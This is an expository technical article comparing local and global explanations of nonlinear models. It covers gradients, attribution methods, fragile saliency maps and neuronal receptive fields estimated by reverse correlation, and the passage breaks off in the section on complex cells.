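# Local and global explanations of nonlinear models: gradients, receptive fields and path-integrated attributions

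## What local and global mean for a nonlinear model

An explanation of a nonlinear model summarizes how its output depends on its inputs. The summary is simpler than the model and usually linear, with one number for each input that measures how much that input matters. Engineers use such numbers to find out which pixels led a neural network to label a photograph "cat". Neuroscientists describe visual neurons in a similar way, since a neuron's receptive field, in its simplest form, is also a set of weights, one for each point of the stimulus. A local explanation concerns the model's behaviour at or near a single input. A global explanation covers more than that, but the literature contains at least two incompatible accounts of how much more.

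Here a model is a function from many numbers to one. An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score for one label. A sensory neuron's response function takes in, say, the brightness of each point on a screen over the last fraction of a second and returns the expected firing rate. The same calculus applies to both, but an experimenter has to estimate the neuron's function from noisy recordings, while anyone who has a network's weights can compute its function exactly.

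### Slopes, tangents and steps

The derivative of a function of one variable is the slope of its graph. A function of several variables has one slope per variable, called a partial derivative, which is found by treating the other variables as constants. The gradient is the vector of all the partial derivatives at one input. Parr and Howard (2018), in *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning*, work through f(x, y) = 3x²y, whose gradient is [6xy, 3x²]. At x = 1, y = 2 the gradient is [12, 3], so a small rise in x raises f about four times as much as an equal rise in y. At x = 0 the gradient is [0, 0]. A model with several outputs has a gradient for each, and the Jacobian is the matrix whose rows are these gradients. If g(x, y) = 2x + y⁸ is a second output alongside f, the second row is [2, 8y⁷].

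For an image classifier, the gradient has an entry for every pixel. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which raising one colour value of one pixel from 232 to 233 lowers the "cat" score from 96.5% to 96.4%. The change in score roughly measures one partial derivative. Repeating this for every pixel would require a separate run of the network each time. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute gradients during training, computes all the entries in one forward and one backward pass.

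A gradient also yields a forecast. If h is the change in the inputs and ∇f(x) the gradient at x, then

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + h · ∇f(x).

The right-hand side is the tangent line, or the tangent plane if there are several inputs. In the earlier example, 3x²y equals 6 at x = 1, y = 2. If x increases to 1.01, the tangent gives a rise of 0.12, close to the true rise of 0.1206. If x increases to 2, the tangent gives a rise of 12, but the true rise is 18. The derivative at x = 1 is correct, but the second estimate is too low because the function gets steeper between x = 1 and x = 2.

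The true change, f(x + h) − f(x), is a finite difference. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, argue that analysts should use it instead of derivatives. People tend to read a derivative as "the effect of one more unit", but in one of the paper's plots the tangent's error over a one-unit step is almost as large as the actual change. Derivatives are even less informative for decision trees. A tree's prediction function is piecewise constant, so its derivative is zero nearly everywhere, however much the feature matters.

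Finite differences also have drawbacks, as Scholbeck and colleagues acknowledge. The number is exact for the chosen step but doesn't describe the function's shape in between, and a big step can land where there was no training data. They trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on values of x between −5 and 5, and the effect of a one-unit step became erratic for points above 4, where the step leaves that range. Their case is convincing when someone has a definite change in mind, such as one more kilogram of body weight, but less so when the concern is small changes, as with adversarial images, where a barely visible alteration flips the label.

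In many neural networks, the nonlinearity comes from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative values with zero, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A typical unit in the network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get z = w · x + b, and then applies ReLU. The gradient of the unit's output with respect to its inputs is w where z is positive and zero where z is negative. At z = 0, ReLU has a corner with no single slope.

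Without the clipping, the unit is a linear model, f(x) = w · x + b. Its gradient is w at every input. A change h of any size changes the output by w · h, so the tangent approximation is always exact. Since w and b fully describe the function, they determine both its local and its global behavior.

### Three questions about one function

Three questions about a nonlinear model need separate answers: how the output responds to a tiny change at a given input (sensitivity), how much each feature added to the output compared with some reference (contribution), and what the model does over a stated range of inputs (whole-function behavior).

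Contribution needs some definitions. An attribution is a score for each feature, and the baseline is the reference input for the comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the baseline as a stand-in for the absence of a cause, which for object recognition they take to be an all-black image. If x is the input, x′ the baseline and aᵢ the score of feature i, they ask for completeness:

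a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′).

Their paper also contains about the smallest network on which the three questions have different answers. It has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The function equals x when x is below 1, and 1 otherwise. Let the input be 2 and the baseline 0.

The answer to the sensitivity question is 0, because the input is on the flat part of the function, where moving it to 2.1 or 1.9 leaves the output at 1. The answer to the contribution question is 1, because the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, and the only feature accounts for the whole difference. The answer to the whole-function question is a description of the output, which rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and is constant after that.

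The contribution depends on the baseline as much as on the input. It would be 0 with a baseline of 1.5 and 4 with a baseline of −3. Even together, the gradient and the contribution don't determine the function. Another function could rise from 0 at x = 0 to 5 at x = 1, drop to 1 by x = 1.5 and stay there. It would have the same gradient at 2 and the same contribution relative to 0, but behave quite differently between those points.

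Sundararajan and colleagues count the zero gradient as a failure. They require that if the input and baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. (Confusingly, they call this requirement "Sensitivity".) The gradient breaks this rule, but zero correctly describes the effect of a small change at x = 2 and is wrong only as a measure of the feature's contribution.

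Flat stretches of this kind occur in large networks too. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, from Unofficial Google Data Science, gives the example of a photograph that a 22-layer image network labels "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961. For a linear model, multiplying the gradient by the pixel values and summing the products would give the score apart from its constant term. Here the total is 0.000046. As the picture is brightened from black, the score levels off by about a fifth of full brightness. Some flattening is expected because the score is a probability and cannot exceed 1, but the slope near the actual photograph still accounts for almost none of the score.

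Contribution is even harder to define with more than one feature. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0). The output is 6, and setting either feature to zero reduces it to 0. Removing one feature at a time therefore attributes 6 to each feature, for a total of 12, so completeness requires a further rule for dividing the output between them. Linear models don't have this problem because each feature's effect is independent of the other features' values.

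### Two meanings of "global"

The word "global" is ambiguous because some authors use it for a feature's contribution to the output and others for the whole function. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first usage. It defines a local attribution method as one that describes how the output changes under infinitesimally small perturbations around the input. A global method describes the marginal effect of a feature on the output relative to a baseline.

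Their example is a linear model of the capital an investor will hold in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts in two investments. The local attributions are the coefficients, 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second investment. If the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, then relative to a baseline of zero, the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000 (the paper prints $1,000 by mistake, since its own total is $115,000). The second investment therefore has a much larger coefficient but a much smaller contribution. Both rankings are correct, but the first is for deciding where to put an extra dollar and the second is for explaining the total.

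Ancona and colleagues then remark that the two tasks converge only when the model is linear, although the preceding linear example gave them opposite rankings. They presumably mean that one set of coefficients serves both tasks, since multiplying each sensitivity by its input value gives the exact contribution. In a nonlinear model, the same multiplication can be very inaccurate. For the one-ReLU network at x = 2, it gives 0 × 2 = 0, but the contribution is 1.

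Several papers adopted this vocabulary, but not always in the same way. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) uses "global" for methods that decompose the output difference from a baseline. *GANMEX* (2020) cites the same definitions but classifies gradient times input as local, whereas Ancona and colleagues had classified it as global. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) follow Ancona and colleagues and warn that another paper they cite uses the terms differently. They also advise against evaluating local and global attributions against each other, since the two capture different things.

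Elsewhere "global" refers to the model as a whole. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a global attribution depends only on the model, so a feature such as age gets one constant score, while a local attribution gives each patient a separate score. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) makes the same distinction. In this usage, any explanation of a single prediction is local, however distant the baseline. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, therefore classify integrated gradients as local, even though it averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) do the same in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Ancona and colleagues call the method global, but its inventors agree with Han and colleagues, acknowledging in a blog post that it offers no direct global understanding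 of the network.

Mucsányi and colleagues resolve the ambiguity most cleanly by treating the scope of an explanation and the size of the perturbation as independent. An explanation can be local in scope, covering a single photograph, and still compare that photograph with a distant input such as a black image. It helps to avoid the contested word "global" where possible, using "baseline-relative attribution" for scores that split up a difference from a baseline and "whole-function description" for an account of the model over a range of inputs. "Global" on its own can then refer to the whole function.

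### Which inputs go into the average

Many of the rival methods are the same calculation on different inputs. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, define the influence of a feature as its partial derivative averaged over a "distribution of interest" that the analyst picks. If the distribution is a single input, the result is the plain gradient. If it is the line from a baseline to the input, the result is close to integrated gradients. The distribution could also be all the pictures of cats, or a whole dataset. Under suitable conditions, the linear receptive field of a neuron is also such an average, taken over the stimuli in an experiment.

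For the one-ReLU network, the slope is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it, so each average is the share of inputs below 1.

| Inputs in the average | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| x = 2 alone | 0 |
| A Gaussian cloud around 2 with standard deviation 1 | about 0.16 |
| The line from the baseline 0 to the input 2 | 0.5 |
| All values from 0 to 10, equally weighted | 0.1 |

All four numbers are correct averages of the same derivative, but only the average along the line from baseline to input gives the contribution when multiplied by the distance between them (0.5 × 2 = 1). The average from 0 to 10 covers the widest range but describes the function poorly, since a straight line of slope 0.1 would have the same average. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that effects of opposite sign may also cancel, so that a feature with strong effects everywhere seems to have none. For example, the average slope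 of x² between −5 and 5 is zero.

Han and colleagues reach a similar view through curve fitting, showing that eight popular methods each find the best linear approximation to the model in some neighbourhood, and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. Some of the eight, including integrated gradients, measure error as a mismatch in slopes, and the best fit is an average gradient. Others switch features on and off and minimise the squared error in the output, so they can only loosely be described as averaging gradients.

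Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the worst error of the best single linear model for the whole function. For the one-ReLU network, the best linear fit around x = 2 is the constant 1, which is exact for every x above 1 but off by 10 at x = −9. They conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone has specified the neighbourhood.

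## The gradient at one input and how far it holds

The plain gradient is the most local explanation possible, since it describes the function at a single input. Most complaints about it concern larger steps than it describes, so a user needs to know how far from that input the tangent stays close to the function.

### Gradient maps

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) displayed the gradient of an image classifier as a picture called a saliency map. They began with a linear classifier, where the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. For a deep network, they replaced the weights with the derivatives of the class score at the given image. A colour pixel has three derivatives, and they took the largest absolute value, which discards the sign. They credited Baehrens and colleagues (2010) with a similar technique.

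"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" interprets the bright pixels in its gradient maps as those that need the smallest change to affect the score the most. The paper also assumes that these pixels lie on the object, which held up only moderately well. In a 2013 contest to locate objects in photographs, boxes derived from the maps had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Unlike the winner's network, the paper's network was trained only on class labels, without object positions.

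A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each input value by its gradient, which gives exact contributions in a linear model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that it also matches one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (a method that passes the output score back through the network by fixed rules), apart from a scaling factor and a small stabilizing term. With this method, a black pixel with value zero always scores zero, however large its gradient.

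*Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) describes an older alternative to the gradient, in which Zeiler and Fergus slid a small grey square across a photograph and recorded the drop in the score at each position. This takes hundreds of runs per image, so the gradient is an attractive shortcut. But the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it may not predict the effect of a large one, such as covering part of a dog's face.

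### The error of the tangent

Taylor's theorem gives the error of the tangent exactly. In the form that Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) use in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, for a function with continuous second derivatives,

f(x + h) = f(x) + h · ∇f(x) + ½ hᵀ H(ξ) h.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and ξ is some point on the line between x and x + h. The last term, the remainder, is the error of the tangent approximation.

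For the earlier example 3x²y at y = 2, the second derivative with respect to x is 12, so a step h in x has a remainder of 6h². This gives 0.0006 for a step of 0.01 and 6 for a step of 1, which accounts for both errors found there. A step 100 times as long makes the error 10,000 times as large but the tangent's estimate only 100 times as large, so the error relative to that estimate grows 100-fold.

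More generally, if the curvature along the line never exceeds M in any direction, the error is at most ½M‖h‖², where ‖h‖ is the length of the step. A step shorter than √(2e/M) therefore keeps the error below a tolerance e, and quadrupling M halves that length.

When there are many inputs, a change that is hard to see can still be a long step for the tangent approximation. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 values. Changing each of them by 8/256 on a scale from 0 to 1 is hard to see, but the step has a length of about 16, whereas changing a single value from 0 to 1 is a step of length 1.

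### Linear regions

The remainder formula doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose curvature is zero almost everywhere. At a given input, each unit is either on or off (clipped to zero). As long as no unit switches, every layer multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants, so the network computes a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that share an on-off pattern form a linear region. Within it the gradient is constant and the tangent is exact, but the gradient jumps at the border, where a unit switches.

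Past a single border, the tangent's error grows in proportion to the distance from the border. For the one-ReLU network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the tangent at x = 2 is exact down to the border at x = 1. At x = −1, two units past the border, it is off by 2.

The distance to the nearest border is easy to compute. A unit switches where z, the value it receives before the ReLU, reaches zero, which is |z| / ‖∇z‖ away in the steepest direction. The smallest such distance over all units is the distance to the border. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, measured it in small networks trained on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Averaged over 10,000 random points, it stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, where N is the number of units. For three layers of 64 units, that is between about 0.002 and 0.008. Real digits gave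 similar results. Individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude.

They also proved that, for networks with random weights, the average distance is at least a constant divided by N. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) gives an upper bound with the same scaling. If this scaling also holds for much larger ReLU networks, their regions are very small.

In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) measured the distance from an image to the border of its linear region. The median was 0.0006 for a four-layer MNIST network with 98% accuracy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, changing one pixel by one grey level moves the input more than six times that far. No two of the 10,000 test images lay in the same region. Lee and colleagues then trained networks with an extra penalty that pushes the borders away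 from the data. The median distance rose to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy, and to 0.0297 with a loss of one percentage point. In the network that lost accuracy, some regions contained both 1s and 7s.

These numbers don't by themselves make the tangent a poor approximation. The nearest border lies in one direction, and crossing it switches only one unit, so the gradients on the two sides may be almost the same. Similarly, the slope of a circle drawn with a thousand short straight lines changes very little from one line to the next. How much the gradient changes over a step of practical size matters more than the distance to the nearest border.

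Lee and colleagues also measured this in an 18-layer network for photographs. For each of 1,024 test images, they allowed every pixel value to change by up to 8/256 and searched for the change that altered the gradient the most. The median alteration, summed over all entries of the gradient, was 1,118. Random changes within the same limits gave a median of 777, about 70% as much, so the gradient is sensitive even to changes that weren't chosen to alter it. Only 42 of the 1,024 images changed label under the worst change found. Training with an approximate form of the penalty reduced both medians by only about 6%, a much weaker effect than the fifteen-fold gain in distance on MNIST.

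### Saturation

Border counts are irrelevant to the best-known failure of the gradient, which occurs in perfectly smooth functions. Take f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x). It rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope, 5 exp(−5x), falls from 5 to 0.034 on the way. At x = 1, gradient times input is also 0.034, about a thirtieth of the actual rise. The tangent at x = 1 does well for small steps and very badly for the step back to zero:

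| Step from x = 1 | Tangent's estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.00034 | −0.00035 |
| −0.1 | −0.0034 | −0.0044 |
| −0.5 | −0.017 | −0.075 |
| −1 | −0.034 | −0.993 |

Adding the second derivative at x = 1 corrects little of this error. It changes the estimate of f(0) from 0.960 to 0.875, when the true value is 0. Taylor's theorem requires the second derivative at ξ, which is not known in advance. For the step from 1 to 0, ξ is about 0.51, where the second derivative is −1.92. At x = 1 it is only −0.17, because the function has flattened out there.

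Pramanik and colleagues add a Hessian term to attribution scores for language models, arguing that curvature remains informative where the gradient vanishes. This is true at some inputs, such as the bottom of a parabola, but not in their own example of saturation, log(1 + exp(z)) for very negative z, where the second derivative is about as close to zero as the first. Their method also masks each word or word fragment in turn, and this finite change seems better suited to handling saturation.

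In classifiers, some saturation comes from the last step, the softmax, which converts scores into probabilities. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p). For the "fireboat" photograph, with p = 0.999961, this factor is 0.000039, so almost any gradient of the probability would be tiny. By convention, analysts take the gradient of the score before the softmax, which removes this factor but not any saturation inside the network.

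Like the zero slope of the one-ReLU network, 0.034 is still correct. It is the useful number for someone deciding whether to raise or lower x slightly from 1, and 0.993 would be badly misleading.

### Shattered gradients

Unlike in a smooth function, the gradient at one input of a very deep network may not resemble the gradient at nearby inputs. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built untrained networks with one input and one output, so they could plot the derivative as a curve. They gave each hidden layer 200 ReLU units with random weights and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

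A linear network would have produced a horizontal line. With one hidden layer, the curve looked like a random walk, which drifts up and down but has similar values at neighbouring points. With 24 layers it looked like white noise, and the derivative at one point did not help predict the derivative at the next.

By the chain rule, the derivative is a sum over all paths from input to output, where each path adds the product of its weights if every unit along it is on. The more of these active paths two inputs share, the more similar their gradients are. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of the units in each layer are on for any given input and a quarter are on for both of two inputs. A unit that is on for the first input then has an even chance of being on for the second. Each extra layer therefore halves the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common, so after L layers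 the correlation between their gradients is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

The coin-flip assumption fails for inputs very close together, since they switch on nearly all the same units. The gradient is constant within each linear region, however deep the network is. Balduzzi and colleagues link shattering to the fact that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, but shattering probably doesn't require that many. Hanin and Rolnick proved that with random weights, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. The 24-layer network has 4,800 units, and a few thousand jumps in the gradient over 256 grid points would already average several between neighboring points.

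Residual networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In these networks the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, provided that they also use batch normalization, which rescales units' values to a standard mean and spread. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 if each layer adds only a tenth of its computed change, and 0.1 if it adds the whole change. Without skip connections the correlation is indistinguishable from zero. They saw the same contrast when they used small photographs instead of the one-dimensional grid. At 50 layers, a residual network still had groups of images with similar gradients, but a plain network did not.

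These results all concern networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues studied why deep networks are hard to train, and they expected shattering to decrease during training. The 1/2^L result is therefore weak evidence about any trained classifier, especially one with skip connections.

Even in the white-noise case, each of the 256 derivatives is correct. The output is the running sum of these slopes, and its curve is much less jagged than theirs because the ups and downs partly cancel. The output can therefore change modestly and predictably over a long step, even when that change is almost unrelated to the slope at the starting point.

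### Fragile maps

Trained networks have a milder version of this problem. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a trained network classified correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels. When they chose the changes at random, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. When they searched for damaging changes, they could alter the map much more, in one case moving its focus from a truck to a cloud above it. The labels stayed the same, and the network's confidence hardly changed.

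The 30% figure overstates the visible effect of random noise. Ghorbani and colleagues report that the noise reshuffled the top pixels without substantially changing the map's overall shape. The deliberate changes are more worrying.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the target map in advance. They adjusted an image over a few thousand small steps, penalizing any change in the network's output and any difference between the image's map and the target. They gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and another image a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". In tests on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, no classification changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

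For example, a small ReLU network can compute max(x₁, x₂), the larger of its two input features. At (1.01, 1), the output is 1.01 and the gradient is [1, 0]. At (1, 1.01), the output is still 1.01, but the gradient is [0, 1]. A small change in the input has moved all the importance from one feature to the other.

Ghorbani and colleagues explain fragility with the Hessian. For a small change δ in a smooth network, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ. They work this out for a model with one nonlinearity, g(w · x), where every entry of the gradient changes by the relative amount

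(w · δ) g″(w · x) / g′(w · x).

If δ moves every input by a small ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w · δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum can grow with the number of inputs even if the length of w is fixed, so many invisible changes can add up to a large w · δ.

This explains why high dimension matters, but it can't explain how an image of a dog could get the map of a cat. In the one-nonlinearity model, every entry of the map changes by the same factor, so the map gets brighter or dimmer but its pattern stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues normalize their maps, which would remove even that change. Changing the pattern requires at least two units with different weights, as in the max function.

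The geometric account of Dombrowski and colleagues deals with the pattern directly. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Someone who moves along the surface sees the gradient turn only where the surface bends. If n is the gradient rescaled to length 1, then for two nearby points p and q on the surface,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| d(p, q),

where λ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood and d(p, q) is the distance along it. For the max function the surface is two straight lines that meet at a right angle, and all the bending happens at the corner.

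The theorem applies only to smooth networks, so Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a softplus, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)). This rounds off the ReLU's corner, and a smaller β makes it rounder. Their curvature bound is proportional to β, but because it is only an upper bound, the evidence that real networks bend this sharply comes from the experiments.

The same idea suggests a remedy, which is to keep the classifier unchanged and compute the map on a copy with softplus units and a β of about 1. This largely restored the original maps of manipulated images, and attacks on the smoothed maps themselves were less successful. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, had a similar effect. Both methods replace the exact gradient at one input with something closer to an average over nearby inputs.

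Ghorbani and colleagues defend the gradient by pointing out that both maps, before and after the change, correctly describe the network's response to infinitesimal changes at their own inputs, and that the maps differ because the network responds so differently at the two inputs. This is plainly right for the max function, where only the larger input has any effect at each point. The defence is less reassuring for a doctor who has one map of one scan and can't tell that an indistinguishable scan would have highlighted other tissue. It would be sensible to recompute the map on a few slightly noisy copies of the scan before using it to decide where to take a biopsy.

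### Directions that the data leave open

A classifier's gradient can also change while its outputs on real inputs stay the same. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) show in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that, for any classifier and almost any gradient map, there is another classifier that has that map and agrees with the original on all the data.

The reason is that real inputs fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most arrays of pixel values, for example, look like static. Suppose the real inputs lie on a d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space. The outputs on this surface determine the slopes along it, but not the slopes in the other D − d directions, because a step in any of those leads away from the data. Anders and colleagues keep the d slopes along the surface and set the rest to match a target map. With suitably scaled maps, the mean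 squared difference from the target is then at most d/D, which is small when d is much smaller than D.

In a simple example, a bank scores loan applicants as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient, [0.9, 0.1], shows the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes, which are always 0.4 × income. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The gradient for gender, income and taxes becomes [0.9, 400.1, −1000], so gender is barely visible on a chart.

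The entry for gender is still 0.9, so an auditor who looked at that number alone would catch the bank. The trick fools people who rank features by the size of their scores. The effect of income on real applicants has not changed either, because each extra unit of income comes with 0.4 more in taxes, and 400.1 − 0.4 × 1000 = 0.1.

No such formula is available for neural networks, so Anders and colleagues train a copy to reproduce both the original outputs and the target map. The result is approximate but carries over to test data. A similar problem arises even without intent to deceive, because ordinary training also leaves the slopes away from the data undetermined. Part of an ordinary gradient map may therefore be left over from the random initial weights.

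Those slopes are still real properties of the model. If a clerk mistyped an applicant's taxes, the bank's second classifier would produce a very different score and the first would not, as the gradients correctly indicate. These are the directions to examine when studying how a model handles corrupted or hostile inputs, but they don't belong in an account of how it treats ordinary applicants.

Anders and colleagues project the gradient onto the data surface, keeping only the part that lies along it. In the loan example, both classifiers then get the same scores, about [0.9, 0.09, 0.03], and gender again ranks highest. The projection requires knowing the surface, which is easy for a fixed tax rate and much harder for photographs.

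## The linear receptive field as an average of gradients

An experimenter cannot run backpropagation on a living neuron and has only the stimuli and the times of the neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses it sends to other cells. These data are too noisy to estimate the slope of the neuron's response at one stimulus, but the average slope over a large set of stimuli can be estimated. Under the right conditions, that average is the neuron's linear receptive field.

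### Reverse correlation

The standard procedure is reverse correlation, which Chichilnisky (2001) explains for retinal cells in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*. The experimenter shows a random stimulus, often a checkerboard whose squares each take a new random brightness in every frame, and records the spikes. For each spike, the experimenter takes the stretch of stimulus just before it, long enough to include everything that could still have affected the neuron. The spike-triggered average (STA) is the mean of these stretches minus the mean of all stimuli.

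Each stretch is one input vector. With 256 pixels, three colours and 15 frames, the vector has 11,520 entries. In the STA of one monkey cell, Chichilnisky found a bright patch with a faint dark ring at 45 milliseconds before the spike, and almost nothing earlier than 200 milliseconds before it. The cell therefore tended to fire shortly after that spot on the screen got brighter.

If the stimulus values are correlated, the STA can also give weight to pixels that have no effect on the firing rate. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the firing rate rises and falls with the first pixel only. Spikes tend to follow frames in which the first pixel is bright, and in those frames the second is usually fairly bright too, so the STA is proportional to [1, 0.5]. Multiplying it by the inverse of the stimulus covariance matrix gives a vector proportional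 to [1, 0], which correctly gives the second pixel no weight.

With this correction, the STA is also the answer to a regression problem. Let f(x) be the expected number of spikes after stimulus x, and let m and C be the mean and covariance matrix of the stimuli. The linear receptive field is

w = C⁻¹ E[(x − m) f(x)],

where E[(x − m) f(x)] is the STA times the mean spike count. As Calabrese, Schumacher and colleagues (2011) note in *A Generalized Linear Model for Estimating Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields*, this is the least-squares filter. Whatever the neuron does, no other linear predictor has a smaller mean squared error over the stimuli in the experiment. For uncorrelated noise with variance σ², the formula reduces to the mean rate times the STA divided by σ², the version in the textbook *Theoretical Neuroscience* (2000).

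### Stein's lemma

Nothing in this procedure involves a derivative. The link to the gradient comes from Stein's lemma, which holds if the stimuli have a Gaussian distribution:

C⁻¹ E[(x − m) f(x)] = E[∇f(x)].

The left side is the linear receptive field and the right side is the gradient averaged over the stimuli. The proof for one variable takes two steps. A Gaussian density p(x) with mean m and variance σ² has the slope p′(x) = −(x − m) p(x) / σ². Integration by parts then moves the derivative from f to p:

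E[f′(x)] = ∫ f′(x) p(x) dx = −∫ f(x) p′(x) dx = E[(x − m) f(x)] / σ².

The boundary term vanishes unless f grows faster than the Gaussian density decays. The same argument works with several variables, using ∇p(x) = −C⁻¹(x − m) p(x).

Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck, in *Features and dimensions*, use the zero-mean version to analyse a neuron in the fly's visual system, and *Intrinsic gain modulation and adaptive neural coding* (2008) applies the same integration by parts to the STA. Bussgang's theorem of 1952 is a related result in engineering. If a Gaussian signal passes through a distorting device, such as an amplifier that clips loud sounds, the correlation between input and output is a constant multiple of the input's correlation with itself. By Stein's lemma, the constant is the average slope of the device's input-output curve.

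For the one-ReLU network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with inputs drawn from a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the average gradient is 0.16. Averaging (x − 2) f(x) gives the same value and requires only the inputs and outputs.

Working from outputs has an advantage when the function jumps. Suppose a neuron fires once whenever x exceeds a threshold and otherwise stays silent. The slope of its response is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so gradients computed at sampled stimuli would all be zero. The left side of the lemma is still positive and equals p at the threshold, as if the jump were a very steep slope.

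The lemma holds for Gaussian clouds of any width. A narrow cloud around one stimulus measures sensitivity near that stimulus, while a typical receptive-field experiment uses a wide cloud that covers much of what the screen can display.

### The linear-nonlinear model

Real neurons are not linear. A firing rate can't fall below zero, and it levels off at some maximum. The linear-nonlinear (LN) model allows for this by applying one linear filter k and then a fixed nonlinear function N to the filter's output:

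f(x) = N(k · x).

By the chain rule, its gradient at x is N′(k · x) k. At every stimulus the gradient lies along k, so the average does too:

E[∇f(x)] = E[N′(k · x)] k.

The stimuli affect only the length of the average gradient. Suppose N is zero until k · x reaches 2 and then rises with slope 1. If k · x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 2.3% of the stimuli exceed the threshold, and the receptive field is 0.023k. Doubling the contrast of the noise raises the share to 16% and makes the receptive field seven times as long, at 0.16k, although the neuron has not changed.

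Chichilnisky proves the result about direction without calculus. Each stimulus has a mirror image across the line through k, which has the same value of k · x and therefore the same expected response. If the two stimuli are equally likely, their components perpendicular to k cancel in the average, leaving only the component along k. The proof assumes only that stimuli of equal length are equally probable, so N need not be smooth and the stimulus distribution need not be Gaussian.

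Once the filter is known up to scale, N is easy to estimate. The experimenter computes the filter's output in every time bin, groups bins with similar outputs and plots each group's mean spike count. Chichilnisky tested the finished model on one monkey cell with a new noise sequence. The model predicted a single trial with a typical error of 0.384 spikes per bin, while using the average of nine earlier trials with the identical sequence as the prediction gave nearly the same error, 0.382. For a second cell, the model's error was 0.499, compared with 0.465 for the repeated trials. Both tests used the same kind of noise that the model was fitted to, which is an easier test than a new kind of stimulus.

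The estimate also requires many spikes. *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques* (Paninski, 2003) derives the expected angle between the STA and the true filter. If the average stimulus preceding a spike is shifted along k by one standard deviation of the noise, the angle is about √((d − 1)/n) radians for d stimulus values and n spikes. Limiting the error to about six degrees then takes roughly 4,700 spikes for a stimulus of 48 values and over a million for one of 11,520, so experimenters often settle for coarse pixels.

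### Slopes that cancel

An average of gradients can be zero even for a neuron that responds strongly. For example, f(x) = x² has slope 2x, so its average slope over Gaussian stimuli with mean m is 2m. If the mean is 0, the slopes cancel, and the best linear predictor is a constant that explains none of the variance in the response. If the mean and standard deviation are both 1, the average slope is 2 and the best linear predictor explains two-thirds of the variance, although the function is the same.

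Complex cells in the visual cortex behave roughly like x². Many of them respond to an edge of a certain orientation whether it runs from dark to light or from light to dark. The usual model, called the energy model, has two filters and adds the squares of their outputs:

f(x) = (k₁ · x)² + (k₂ · x)².

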